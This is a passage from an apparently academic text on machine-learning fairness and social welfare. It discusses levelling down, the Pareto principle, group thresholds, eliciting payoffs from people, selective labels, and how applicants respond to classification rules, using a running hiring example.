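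Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In the example, the employer still gains a little, because the people it drops are less likely to be suitable than it would like. If it instead chose the 60 at random from those it had admitted from A, 48 would be suitable. The employer would lose 24, the customers 84 and group A 60, and nobody would gain. If equality is good in itself, such a change is an improvement in at least one respect, which critics find hard to believe. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp.

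Levelling down also happens in practice. Under a legal settlement, Meta has to reduce demographic skew in who sees certain adverts, but the settlement's metrics don't require total views to stay the same. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting system with real adverts. The system reduced the differences that the metrics measure but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer adverts for opportunities such as jobs.

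Admitting more people isn't always kinder, though. If each wrongly admitted applicant loses 1, the 60 extra admissions leave group B worse off by 30 (15 − 45 = −30). What looks like levelling up then leaves group B, the employer and the customers worse off, and group A no better off.

### A stricter constraint that hurts both groups

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, looked for this problem in the support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method that separates two classes with a straight boundary and favors a wide margin on both sides. They added a fairness constraint that limits how strongly group membership can vary with a person's distance from the boundary. Lowering the constraint's tolerance, ε, makes it stricter. They measured each group's welfare as the share of its members whom the classifier admits.

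Tightening the constraint never reduces the classifier's training loss, and it often has no effect on the groups. Over some ranges of ε, the boundary moves and the loss rises, but no individual's decision changes. At certain values, someone's decision does change, and that person may go from admitted to rejected. Hu and Chen prove that a decision maker who always prefers the stricter classifier will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, under which a planner should prefer an option if everyone prefers it.

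They then ran the method on the Adult dataset, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, with men and women as the two groups. The constraint affected the results only when its tolerance was below about 0.175. As they tightened it further, the groups' welfare rose and fell. At some settings, men, women and the learner were all worse off under a "fairer" classifier than under a less fair one.

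The result shows that a smaller gap doesn't guarantee any benefit, but equality itself may not be the cause of the worse result. Hu and Chen constrain a proxy for the gap in admission rates, because the proxy is easier to optimise, and both groups share one decision boundary. An employer that could set a separate threshold for each group would normally equalise the admission rates by lowering one and raising the other. Its profit from each group falls as that group's rate moves away from the most profitable one, so a common rate above or below both groups' most profitable rates would lose money unnecessarily. Hu and Chen also count every admission as a benefit, and by "everyone" they mean the learner and the average of each group, so some individuals may gain even when both averages fall.

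*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) describes a similar inefficiency on three classification tasks when developers add a penalty for unfairness to the training loss. It proposes adjusting the weights on the groups' losses instead, which keeps the model at a point where no group can do better without another doing worse.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue far more generally that every non-welfarist method will, in some possible situation, choose an option that everyone likes less than an alternative. A method is non-welfarist if it gives weight to anything besides a policy's effects on individuals' well-being.

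Suppose two hiring rules leave each person exactly as well off under one as under the other, because the company compensates anyone who would have done better under the first rule than under the second. Only the first rule has equal admission rates, so someone who gives equal rates any weight of their own must rank it higher. If everyone also receives a small sum of money under the second rule, everybody prefers that rule. But if the sum is too small to outweigh the concern for equal rates, the person ranking the rules still picks the first. This argument assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny amount of money can't cause a sudden jump in the ranking.

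In *Fairness versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell exempt many purely distributive notions from their criticism, including some concerns for equality. A prioritarian planner, for example, looks only at how well off people are and always approves of a gain that leaves nobody worse off.

A planner can care about the gap between groups without violating the Pareto principle, as long as the gap is in payoffs and the weight on it isn't too large. Suppose the planner adds up all the payoffs and subtracts c points for each full point of difference between the groups' average payoffs. If any job is worth +1, the gap at the standard setting is 0.12. Taking one job away from someone in group A lowers the sum by 1 and narrows the gap by 1/500, so this kind of levelling down counts as an improvement on its own only if c is above 500. The 60 extra admissions from group B lower the sum by 30 and remove the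 whole gap, so the planner approves of them if 0.12c is more than 30, or c is above 250. If c is between 250 and 500, the planner accepts a lower total to reduce the gap but never accepts a change that harms some people and helps nobody. A strict requirement of equality is equivalent to an infinite c, which is why it can favour levelling down.

### Replies to the theorem

Howard Chang argues in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that fairness can matter independently without ever overriding a unanimous preference. Chang describes an approach in which people have a right to the fairest available option but can waive it. If everyone prefers another option, society should choose that one. Otherwise, fairness takes priority.

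This approach gives up both the continuity assumption and the assumption that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell had objected that it lets the tiniest administrative saving outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only if everyone, including the people treated unfairly, would rather have the saving. That seems a good answer, because it is hard to see whom the unfairness then wrongs. In a reply to other critics under their original title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept that a broader conclusion about how different societies should choose requires further assumptions. They say they were targeting any principle that bases one society's decisions partly on something other than well-being.

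Chang adds that the waivable version of fairness would almost always lead to the same choices as the ordinary one, because it is so hard to find out whether everyone agrees. Hiring supports this, since among 1,000 applicants, an employer and its customers, somebody nearly always gains from a fairness rule and so has a reason not to waive it. The theorem is a problem for fairness as a first principle, but it rarely determines which threshold a company should use.

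Another reply is that institutions owe people equal treatment, whether or not it makes the outcome better. Suppose a town lends its sports hall to every religious group except one. Closing the hall to all of them helps nobody materially, but many people would think it less wrong than continuing to exclude one group. The example is persuasive because the town is insulting the excluded group. The argument applies well to an employer that ignores good applicants from group B, but less well to one that makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups and hires fewer people from B because fewer of them have the training.

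A welfarist can accept part of this reply by counting the insult as a harm. If the gap in admission rates lowers the well-being of each of the 500 people in group B by more than 0.12 points, closing it is worth more to the applicants as a whole than the 60 jobs lost in group A. In that case, levelling down isn't worse for everyone. But the welfarist can't accept that the gap would still be wrong if nobody minded it.

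The most practical reply is that the evaluator's figures may be wrong. The estimated losses from admitting 60 more people from group B depend on only 15 of them being suitable, a number that comes from the company's own records. If managers have underrated people from group B for years, the true number could be higher. If 40 of the 60 are suitable, the employer breaks even (40 − 2 × 20 = 0), the customers gain 60 and group B gains 60. An equality rule that looked harmful on paper would then help almost everyone. This is a reason to require equal admission rates when an outsider can't check who is suitable. It defends equality as a way of improving people's lives when information is bad, so it isn't an objection to Kaplow and Shavell. A regulator who has the wrong payoffs can also make matters worse, just as an employer can.

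### What someone behind the veil would choose

If people who didn't know which group they belonged to would choose the usual fairness criteria, the criteria would have a basis in welfare after all. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, examine this idea. Their chooser faces two lotteries behind the veil of ignorance, the first for group membership and the second for everything else, and may be especially averse to the risk of landing in the worse-off group. Formally, the chooser maximises

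Σ p_g × φ(U_g),

where p_g is the share of people in group g, U_g is that group's average payoff, and φ is a rising function that flattens out if the chooser dislikes inequality between groups.

Their example involves a medical treatment and an algorithm that knows only which group a patient is in. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 need the treatment, the groups are equally large, and a patient gets a payoff of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The person behind the veil treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which is right for 80% of patients in each group.

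Equal error rates would rule this out. Because the algorithm has no other information about the patients, it can meet that criterion only by treating both groups with the same probability, q. The share of right decisions is then 0.2 + 0.6q in group 1 and 0.8 − 0.6q in group 0. At q = 1/2 both groups get 50%. At q = 1 group 1 keeps its 80%, but group 0 falls to 20%. No value of q gives either group more than 80%, so the constraint harms at least one group and helps neither. Liang and Lu point out that a stronger dislike of inequality increases the chooser's disagreement with the constraint. Loosening the constraint doesn't remove the disagreement, because the chooser's rule has the largest possible difference in treatment rates.

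They also prove a general result for four constraints: equal admission rates, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, and the last two together. For any of these constraints and any chooser of this kind, there is some population for which the two approaches lead to different decisions. The approaches can still agree on other populations. For example, if the same large majority of each group needed treatment, treating everyone would satisfy both approaches.

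The proof assumes that some people are better off with one decision and others with the opposite one. This is true of the treatment, and of jobs if a wrongful admission does harm, but not if every applicant gains from admission. Suppose the company has exactly 440 jobs to fill and a job is worth +1 to any applicant. Someone behind the veil who is averse to group risk would want 220 people from each group, and so equal admission rates, because moving a job from the group with more to the group with fewer always raises the total. Whether the criterion has a basis in welfare therefore depends on the payoff table and on whether the number of jobs is fixed.

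Liang and Lu conclude only that fairness criteria need some other justification, not that the criteria are mistaken. They also suggest a common formula, in which the designer maximises a measure of performance minus a measure of unfairness. An infinite penalty gives the usual constraint, and a particular finite penalty gives the choice behind the veil.

### Efficient first, then fair

*Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) proposes a compromise for social and health programmes, inspired by the medical principle "first do no harm". The planner first discards every policy that could be improved for one group without harming the other, then picks the fairest of those that remain.

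Suppose a programme has 40 places for two groups of 50 people, and a place is worth 1 point to someone in the first group and 3 points to someone in the second. A planner who only minimises the difference between the groups' average gains can do no better than offering no places, since both groups then gain nothing. Viviano and Bradic use an example of this kind to show why efficiency should come first. Their method requires the planner to fill all 40 places. The fairest division is then 30 for the first group and 10 for the second, which gives each group 30 points.

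Each efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the two groups' welfare. Planners usually have to fix the weights in advance and defend them. Viviano and Bradic instead use a fairness measure to choose the weights, so the resulting policy is at least as fair, by that measure, as one with any fixed weights.

However, putting efficiency first protects less welfare than it seems to. The method rules out policies that waste places, but it doesn't limit how much total welfare the planner may give up for fairness. Giving all 40 places to the second group, for example, would produce 120 points instead of 60. The method also counts only the groups being judged, so it leaves out losses to an employer or to customers. And if the groups don't compete for places and each can have its own threshold, the planner can choose the best policy for each group, so the fairness measure doesn't affect the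 choice.

Other proposals prevent levelling down directly. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which criticises the field for often achieving fairness by making every group worse off, proposes minimum rates that the system must reach for each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a baseline below which no group may fall, and *Yielding Fairness* (2026) requires that no group's level of objections to a ranking's decisions rise. With current admission rates as the baseline, the company could equalise its rates only by admitting 60 more people from group B. If it has only 440 posts, admitting 220 people from each group would breach group A's baseline. That wouldn't be levelling down, because group B would gain the 30 jobs that group A lost. A baseline also protects any advantage a group already has, including one that results from past discrimination.

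### Separate thresholds for each group

Wilms and Heitz describe all the best compromises between the evaluator's payoff and a fairness score. The score can be any single number calculated from the groups' average payoffs, such as the difference between them. They combine a table for the evaluator with one of the two tables for subjects introduced earlier:

| | Evaluator | Subjects, if any admission helps | Subjects, if wrongful admission harms |
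|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly admitted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly admitted | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who is not concerned with fairness admits everyone whose chance of being suitable is at least 1/3. Wilms and Heitz prove that every best compromise uses a threshold for each group, generally a different one. Surprisingly, a threshold may be a maximum instead of a minimum, so that the evaluator admits the people below it.

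The proof works by swapping people. In the table where any admission helps, suppose the evaluator admits someone with a 40% chance of being suitable and rejects someone from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping them doesn't change the group's average payoff, so the fairness score stays the same, but the evaluator gains 0.45 on average (1.5 × 0.3). The evaluator can keep swapping until everyone it admits has a higher chance of being suitable than everyone it rejects, which is an ordinary minimum threshold. Because the score depends only on the groups' averages, the evaluator can do this in each group separately.

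The exchanges work differently when wrongful admission does harm. A subject with probability p then gains 2p − 1 on average from admission, which is negative below 1/2, while the evaluator gains 1.5p − 0.5. Suppose the evaluator wants to close a gap by lowering the better-off group's average. It can admit people who will probably be harmed, or reject people who would probably benefit:

| Chance of being suitable | Change | Cost to evaluator | Loss to subject | Cost per point of loss |
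|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Admit | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0% | Admit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Reject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | Reject | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 60% | Reject | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

The evaluator loses least by first admitting the people it would otherwise have rejected. Once it has admitted the whole group, it loses least by setting a maximum threshold and rejecting the most suitable people, since each of them has the most to lose and it needs fewer rejections to bring the average down.

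Wilms and Heitz demonstrate this with two invented groups of equal size. The average chance of being suitable is 45% in group 0 and 62.5% in group 1. They tried 1,000 thresholds for each group, both as minimums and as maximums, for about four million combinations. When admission benefits even unsuitable people, every best compromise uses minimum thresholds. When admission harms unsuitable people, this holds only while the evaluator accepts a difference of more than 0.18 between the groups' average payoffs. At a difference of 0.18, group 0 has a minimum threshold of 42% and everyone in group 1 is admitted. At smaller differences, group 1 has a maximum threshold.

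Their distributions imply that the best rule giving both groups the same average payoff admits people from group 0 with at least a 44% chance of being suitable and people from group 1 with *at most* about a 73% chance. It turns away the most suitable members of group 1, more than a quarter of the group. Compared with the evaluator's unconstrained rule, group 0's average payoff rises from about 0.01 to 0.07, while group 1's falls from about 0.27 to 0.07, so most of the equality comes from making group 1 worse off.

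In the earlier example of the life-saving treatment with severe side effects, this rule would turn away the patients in group 1 who are most likely to need it. Wilms and Heitz note that earlier papers call such behaviour "cherry-picking" or "within-group unfairness", and that it is disputed whether it is morally permissible. Anyone who insists on equal averages should perhaps still prefer the maximum threshold, because with minimum thresholds alone the evaluator would have to reject about nine tenths of group 1 or more to close the gap in this example, and would lose much more by doing so.

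I think a better response is to drop the demand for equal averages here. The harmful payoff table leads to a maximum threshold only when combined with a score that rewards making group 1 worse off. The theorem also covers scores that don't, such as the average payoff of the worse-off group. With that score, the evaluator would raise group 0's threshold towards 50%, which is best for group 0, and leave group 1's threshold unchanged.

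Forbidding the evaluator to look at group membership may not prevent it from applying different thresholds to different groups. Wilms and Heitz used the Adult data to examine an existing algorithm that searches for good compromises without knowing anyone's sex. When it reduced the gap in admission rates, it behaved as if it had a lower threshold for one sex and a higher one for the other, though the cutoffs weren't sharp. This was presumably because other features in the data predict sex well enough. A company could therefore be using thresholds that a court might consider discriminatory, even if nobody wrote them down.

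The theorem can also help courts in discrimination cases where the question is whether the company could have met its goals with less inequality, because the best compromises provide a benchmark. Finding them requires only a good estimate of how the chances of being suitable are distributed in each group. But the method handles only one fairness score at a time, so it can't be used to require equal true and false positive rates together. It also assumes that the same outcome is worth the same to everyone in a group.

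### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement about the 60 extra admissions is factual. The company could hire a random sample of group B applicants just below its threshold and see how they do. If at least 40 in every 60 succeed, the company doesn't lose by admitting them, and little disagreement remains. If fewer than 30 succeed, and failure hurts an applicant as much as success helps, the admissions harm group B, and even the group's advocates should want something else, such as training. Evidence could also show whether unequal rates make people in group B feel insulted, and whether past performance records are biased against them.

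Suppose all of this turned out as in the first table, with 15 suitable people among the 60, any job worth +1 to an applicant, and nobody upset by the gap itself. People could still disagree about c, the weight on the difference between the groups. Someone with a weight of 200 would keep the standard setting, and someone with a weight of 400 would admit the 60 people from group B. Someone with a weight above 500 would accept fewer jobs for group A even if nobody gained. Experiments on hiring couldn't show that this person is wrong, because the disagreement is over whether equality matters apart from what it does for anyone.

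## Can the gains and losses be measured?

The +1 for a good hire and the −2 for a bad one are invented numbers, and a real company would have to estimate its own. Some users of fairness metrics see this as a reason to avoid payoffs, since an auditor can compare how many people from each group were admitted without knowing what a job is worth to anyone. Welfare economists reply that choosing the metric already involves a guess about that value. Someone who demands equal admission rates, for example, treats a job as worth the same to everyone who gets one.

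The economists are right about that, but their own payoff tables can also be bad guesses. An evaluator or regulator can look for better numbers by asking people, or by inferring them from decisions people already make. If neither works, it can assume plausible values and check how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

### Asking people to compare results

Few people can say how many times worse a bad hire is than a missed good one. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) introduced metric elicitation, which doesn't require them to. A person repeatedly compares two confusion matrices and says which she prefers, and a search algorithm uses her answers to find how she weights the outcomes.

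Her best threshold is L/(G + L), so finding the threshold whose results she likes best also reveals the ratio of L to G. The search goes like this:

1. Start with the whole range of thresholds, from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the range into four equal parts, which gives five thresholds, and calculate the confusion matrix at each.
3. Ask the person to compare each matrix with the next one along.
4. Keep the half of the range nearest her favourite: the lower half, the middle half or the upper half.
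5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint.

This works because her satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls. Suppose a hiring manager has the employer's payoffs but can't put them into words, and the software can use any threshold. In the first round she sees the two middle columns of this table, and the last column is what the search doesn't know:

| Threshold | Rightly admitted | Wrongly admitted | Value to her |
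|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 600 | −800 |
| 0.25 | 360 | 200 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 288 | 80 | 128 |
| 0.75 | 222 | 41 | **140** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She likes 0.75 best, so the search continues between 0.5 and 1. In the next round she also sees 0.625, where the company hires 257 suitable and 57 unsuitable people. Compared with 0.75, that is 35 more good hires and 16 more bad ones, which she values at 35 − (2 × 16) = 3, so she prefers it and the range shrinks to 0.5–0.75. Three more rounds narrow it to 0.656–0.688, if she answers without mistakes and the scores are fairly evenly spread there. The midpoint, 0.672, implies that she considers a bad hire 2.05 times as bad as a good hire is good, compared with the true figure of 2.

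The search takes 20 comparisons, and each further halving of the range takes four more. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, notes that three per halving are enough in practice. The thesis also extends the method to error rates for each group separately, so it could in principle estimate how much someone cares about the gap between groups' error rates. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025) adds costs and rewards that don't appear in a confusion matrix.

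### The ten-person study

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the method on real people. They trained a model to tell malignant tumours from benign ones and showed ten volunteers charts of what would happen to 100 patients at different thresholds. The volunteers chose which of two systems they would prefer their doctor to use. Once the search had found a volunteer's weights, the researchers tested those weights with 15 more comparisons between random pairs of systems.

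All ten volunteers gave more weight to detecting a cancer than to clearing a healthy patient, but the ratio of the two weights ranged from about 1.8 to 31, with six volunteers between 6 and 7. Each volunteer's weights predicted 87% to 100% of their test answers, except for one volunteer at 73%.

Those match rates are weak evidence that the search found the right weights. Hiranandani explains that the test pairs came from a circular region in the middle of the possible results. In about half of such pairs, one system is better on both counts, so any sensible weights give the same answer. Someone with a ratio of 31 and someone with a ratio of 2 would agree on about 87% of the pairs. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison.

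The interviews give better support for the method. None of the volunteers could say with full confidence how much worse one mistake was than the other, and they found comparing results easier. But they wanted to know more about the consequences, such as the cost to the patient and the side effects of treatment, and knowing this might have changed their weights. All ten were 25 to 28 years old and were graduate students or had postgraduate degrees, so their answers are weak evidence of what cancer patients want.

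### Asking the people under judgement

Larger studies have since asked the public and the people affected, mostly with ordinary surveys. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the US and UK about an AI system that decides welfare claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more of them. On average, US participants would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved, and UK participants an increase of 5 points.

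Those averages include both people who claimed benefits and people who didn't. In both countries, claimants were nearly 6 points less favourable to the AI than non-claimants, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Non-claimants also overestimated how favourable claimants were to the AI, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though UK participants were paid for accurate predictions. UK claimants predicted non-claimants' answers with no clear bias. These gaps are modest, but they suggest that an agency can't find out what claimants want by polling the public or asking officials to imagine being poor. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports the same pattern among 3,249 people.

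Survey answers can also be hard to take at face value. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, asked 1,550 Finns what share of innocent passengers a security system could justifiably flag. The estimates were 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, although the consequences of being flagged were the same. The paper cites an estimate that the EU's system would flag 500,000 innocent people a year if it were 99.9% accurate. At 14.7%, it would flag over 70 million. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but they also question whether people can account for harms to others.

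The public may have no single view on hiring. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) offered participants four combinations of bias and inaccuracy. They tended to choose high bias with no inaccuracy for prison, mortgage and insurance decisions, but for jobs no option was a clear favourite. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) studied a job-matching system and sorted its participants into five clusters. Some cared more about finding suitable people and others about excluding unsuitable ones, and only three of the clusters had distinct preferences about fairness metrics.

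Some people's concerns don't fit a payoff table. When *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) let people define fairness in credit rating, their criteria covered how the system reached its decisions as well as what it decided. A person's answers may also change from week to week, so a careful survey would repeat some questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with choices between kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

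### Working backwards from decisions

People's decisions may reveal weights that they can't state. An employer that hires everyone with at least a probability t of being suitable acts as if L/G were t/(1 − t). If t is 75%, it acts as if the loss from a bad hire were three times the gain from a good one.

When the company can choose only among a few settings, its choice reveals a range. Moving from strict to standard adds 80 suitable and 72 unsuitable people, so a company that stays at strict acts as if L were at least 80/72 of G. If it could also have hired everyone or nobody, the ranges are:

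| Setting chosen | Implied cost of a bad hire, relative to the gain from a good one |
|---|---|
| Strict | 1.11 to 5 |
| Standard | 0.4 to 1.11 |
| Loose | 0.06 to 0.4 |

Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, do something similar for individuals. They start with a trained classifier that grants a certain number of loans, and ask what weights would lead a social planner with the same number of loans to pick the same people. The planner ranks people by their weight multiplied by what they would gain from a loan. For this ranking to match the classifier's, the weight must equal

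f(score) × k / (gain from the loan),

where f is a rising function and k is a constant. Suppose two borrowers have the same score, but a loan is worth 1 to the richer one and 3 to the poorer one. A classifier that treats them alike implicitly gives the richer borrower three times the weight. A company that treats an applicant with three other offers like an applicant with none does the same for the first.

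A fairness constraint then shifts weight between people. If it lowers one group's threshold, for example, members of that group get more weight than before at the same score. This makes the judgement behind a metric visible, which supports the economists' side of the argument. But f can be any rising function, so the classifier reveals only which people count more, not how much more. The calculation also requires an estimate of each person's gain from a loan.

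### When behaviour reflects a mistake

A threshold depends on beliefs as well as payoffs. If a company's cutoff is a score of 67%, but its software is overconfident and only half the people hired at that score are suitable, an analyst who looks at how they turn out will conclude that the company minds a bad hire as much as it values a good one. The company actually minds a bad hire twice that much, but doesn't know that its software is wrong. With hiring records alone, the analyst can't tell a tolerant employer from a misinformed one. Telling the company about the error might reveal which it is, because a misinformed employer would raise its cutoff.

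A threshold can also exist for reasons unrelated to what the outcomes are worth. Classification software often defaults to 50%. A company with 100 posts stops after hiring 100 people, however good the next applicant is. If managers get the blame for bad hires but never hear about the good people they turned away, the threshold may reflect what is safe for the managers, even if the company would gain from taking more risks.

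### When a regulator assumes the wrong payoffs

A regulator that can't measure payoffs may assume them instead. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) studies what happens when the assumed payoffs are wrong. In its model, the regulator requires a bank to give two groups the same average payoff, calculated from the assumed payoffs, and the bank complies in the most profitable way.

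In their example, the bank's payoffs are the employer's: +1 for a repaid loan and −2 for a default. With 300 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 200 people at 75%, 100 at 25% | 100 people at 100%, 200 at 0% |
| Loans without a constraint | 200 | 100 |
| Share of good borrowers who get a loan | 86% | 100% |
| Loans after the constraint | 200 | 86 |

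Every borrower values a loan equally, so group 1 is worse off to begin with. But the regulator assumes that a loan benefits only people who will repay, so it requires equal true positive rates, and group 0 has the lower rate. The bank could lend to more of group 0, but the remaining applicants there have only a 25% chance of repaying and would lose it 1.25 each on average. The bank instead refuses about 14 reliable borrowers in group 1, which is cheaper. The constraint therefore harms the group that was already worse off and benefits nobody.

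The regulator misjudged which group needed help. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the assumed and real payoffs agree on which group is worse off, the constraint never harms that group, even if the assumed payoffs are otherwise quite wrong. The most profitable common level lies between the two groups' starting levels, as it does when separate thresholds are used to equalize admission rates, so the worse-off group's level rises. Everyone in that group who would have got a loan without the constraint still gets one.

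They also give a test for regulators who are unsure of the payoffs. If every assumed payoff is within a factor of α of the real one, a group whose assumed average is more than α² times the other's also has the higher real average. Group A's admission rate at the standard setting is 1.32 times group B's. If the company had chosen that setting itself, the test would allow the assumed payoffs to be wrong by a factor of up to about 1.14.

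This helps users of fairness metrics, because finding out which group is worse off is much easier than measuring everyone's payoffs. But the proof assumes that a loan doesn't harm borrowers on average, whatever their observable characteristics. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that this assumption can be relaxed, but the result can fail without it. Suppose all 100 people in one group are certain to repay, while the other group has 10 who are certain to repay and 90 with a 40% chance of repaying. The bank must lend to the same share of each group. Refusing someone in the first group costs it 1 and lending to one of the 90 costs it 0.8, so it lends to everybody. If a borrower gains 1 from repaying and loses 1 from defaulting, the second group's total falls from 10 to −8, even though everyone agreed that it was the worse-off group.

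They defend the assumption by arguing that no rational person would apply for a loan they expected to harm them. This argument holds only if applicants know their own chances about as well as the bank does.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Even correct payoffs are of little use without a count of each outcome to multiply them by. At the standard setting, the company can see that 320 of its 440 hires worked out. But it can't tell which of the 560 people it rejected would have done well, so it can't count the wrongly and rightly rejected separately. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

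Not knowing how many rejected applicants were suitable affects fairness metrics too. If 80 of the 560 rejected applicants were suitable, the true positive rate is 80%, but if 200 were, it is only 62%. An auditor who reports a true positive rate for a real employer has to assume something about people the employer never observed. Admission rates and precision don't require this assumption, which is a practical reason, though not a moral one, to prefer them.

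One remedy is to admit, at random, some of the people the gate would reject. Suppose the company wants to know about the 210 people whom the loose setting would add, and hires 21 of them. If the sample is typical, 6 are suitable and 15 are not, so the employer loses 24 (6 − 30 = −24). Customers lose 3, and if failing at a job harms an applicant, 15 people are worse off for having taken part.

With so few people, the true share of suitable applicants could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 52%. That whole range is below the 67% the employer needs for hiring them to be worthwhile, but it includes the customers' threshold of 33%, so it settles the question only for the employer. Even with 84 people, at a loss of 96 to the employer, the range would be roughly 19% to 38%, which still includes 33%. Random admission is also unacceptable where a single wrongful admission could be disastrous, as with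 airline pilots.

A cheaper method uses differences between evaluators. Suppose two interviewers each see a random 500 of the applicants, and one is stricter than the other:

| | Hired | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict interviewer | 144 | 120 | 24 |
| Lenient interviewer | 220 | 160 | 60 |
| Difference | 76 | 40 | 36 |

Since the two pools are alike, the extra 76 hires show that if the strict interviewer relaxed a little, about 53% of the additional people hired would be suitable. The company doesn't need to run an experiment, because it was going to make these hires anyway.

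The estimate is right only if the lenient interviewer would also hire everyone the strict one would. If the lenient interviewer is a worse judge, she turns away some good applicants whom her colleague would have taken, so the extra hires look worse than the people just below the strict cutoff are. The method also requires random assignment, and it gives no information about applicants whom even the most lenient interviewer rejects.

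### How wrong the payoffs can be

Whether all this uncertainty matters depends on how close the decision is. The table shows how far each payoff in the running example can move, with the other three fixed, before a different one of the three settings becomes best:

| | Employer (strict) | Customers (standard) | Applicants (loose) | Sum of all three (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly admitted | 1: below 1.8 | 2: 0.9 to 2.5 | 1: above −1.59 | 4: 1.8 to 5 |
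| Wrongly admitted | −2: below −1.11 | −1: −2.22 to −0.8 | 1: above −0.4 | −2: −4.44 to −1.6 |
| Wrongly rejected | 0: above −0.8 | 0: −0.5 to 1.1 | 0: below 2.59 | 0: −1 to 2.2 |
| Rightly rejected | 0: above −0.89 | 0: −0.2 to 1.22 | 0: below 1.4 | 0: −0.4 to 2.44 |

The employer could overestimate the gain from a good hire and underestimate the loss from a bad one, both by 28%, and still choose correctly. Customers have a smaller margin for error, since they should prefer the loose setting if a bad hire harms them by 0.75 instead of 1. The applicants' choice depends mostly on whether a wrongful admission harms them by more than 0.4, so a survey of people who lost a job they couldn't do would be more useful than a precise estimate of how much successful applicants gain.

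When the software can use any threshold, small errors in measuring the gains and losses change the decision but do little harm. In the worked search, the manager's total was 143 at a threshold of 0.625 and 140 at 0.75, although the first implies that a bad hire loses 1.7 times what a good one gains and the second implies 3 times. This is also why the last rounds of metric elicitation, which compare pairs that are close together, are the hardest to answer. Hiranandani saw volunteers take longer over such pairs, but a wrong answer there does little damage.

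An evaluator who can't decide between several tables of gains and losses can average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If a bad hire is equally likely to cost 1 or 4, the company should use 2.5. Dyrland and colleagues show that this averaging follows from the ordinary rules for decisions under uncertainty. In their simulations, rough payoffs still did better than the common scores even with typical errors of 15% of the full range, and in some cases as much as 25%.

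Averaging works within one party's table because all the numbers there share a unit. Metric elicitation scales each person's weights to add up to 1, and a threshold reveals only a ratio, so neither can show whether a point for the employer matters as much as a point for an applicant. Someone still has to judge that, but a rough judgement is enough for the three-party sum in the running example.

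## How the best weights change when people respond to the test

The totals so far are for 1,000 applicants who stay the same whatever the company does. Real applicants try to find out what a company is looking for. Some then take a course, some learn to look better than they are, and some give up. Penn and Patty mention in their lecture slides, *Algorithmic Classification*, that the prospect of an audit makes taxpayers less likely to cheat and the prospect of a standardised test makes students more likely to study. Moving the threshold may therefore change how many suitable people there are, and the best threshold for the old pool can be a bad one for the new one.

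### When it pays to become suitable

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) model this response as a choice. The evaluator announces its rule and sticks to it. Each person then decides whether to comply at a private cost c. In hiring, complying means doing the training that makes them suitable. The evaluator sees only a score, which tends to be higher for people who have complied.

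Let r be the difference to a person between getting in and being turned away. Someone who complies gets in with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), and someone who doesn't gets in with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). Complying is worthwhile when

r × TPR − c ≥ r × FPR,

which is the same as

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR).

If the company admits everyone or no one, the two rates are equal and nobody has a reason to train. With a perfect test, the whole reward depends on training.

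Suppose a job is worth 1 to each of the 1,000 applicants, their training costs range evenly from 0 to 1, and each setting keeps its usual error rates. At the strict setting, the incentive is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52, so the 520 people with costs up to 0.52 train. The results are:

| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 520 | 600 | 500 |
| Rightly admitted | 312 | 480 | 475 |
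| Wrongly admitted | 38 | 80 | 225 |
| Employer's total | 235 | **320** | 25 |
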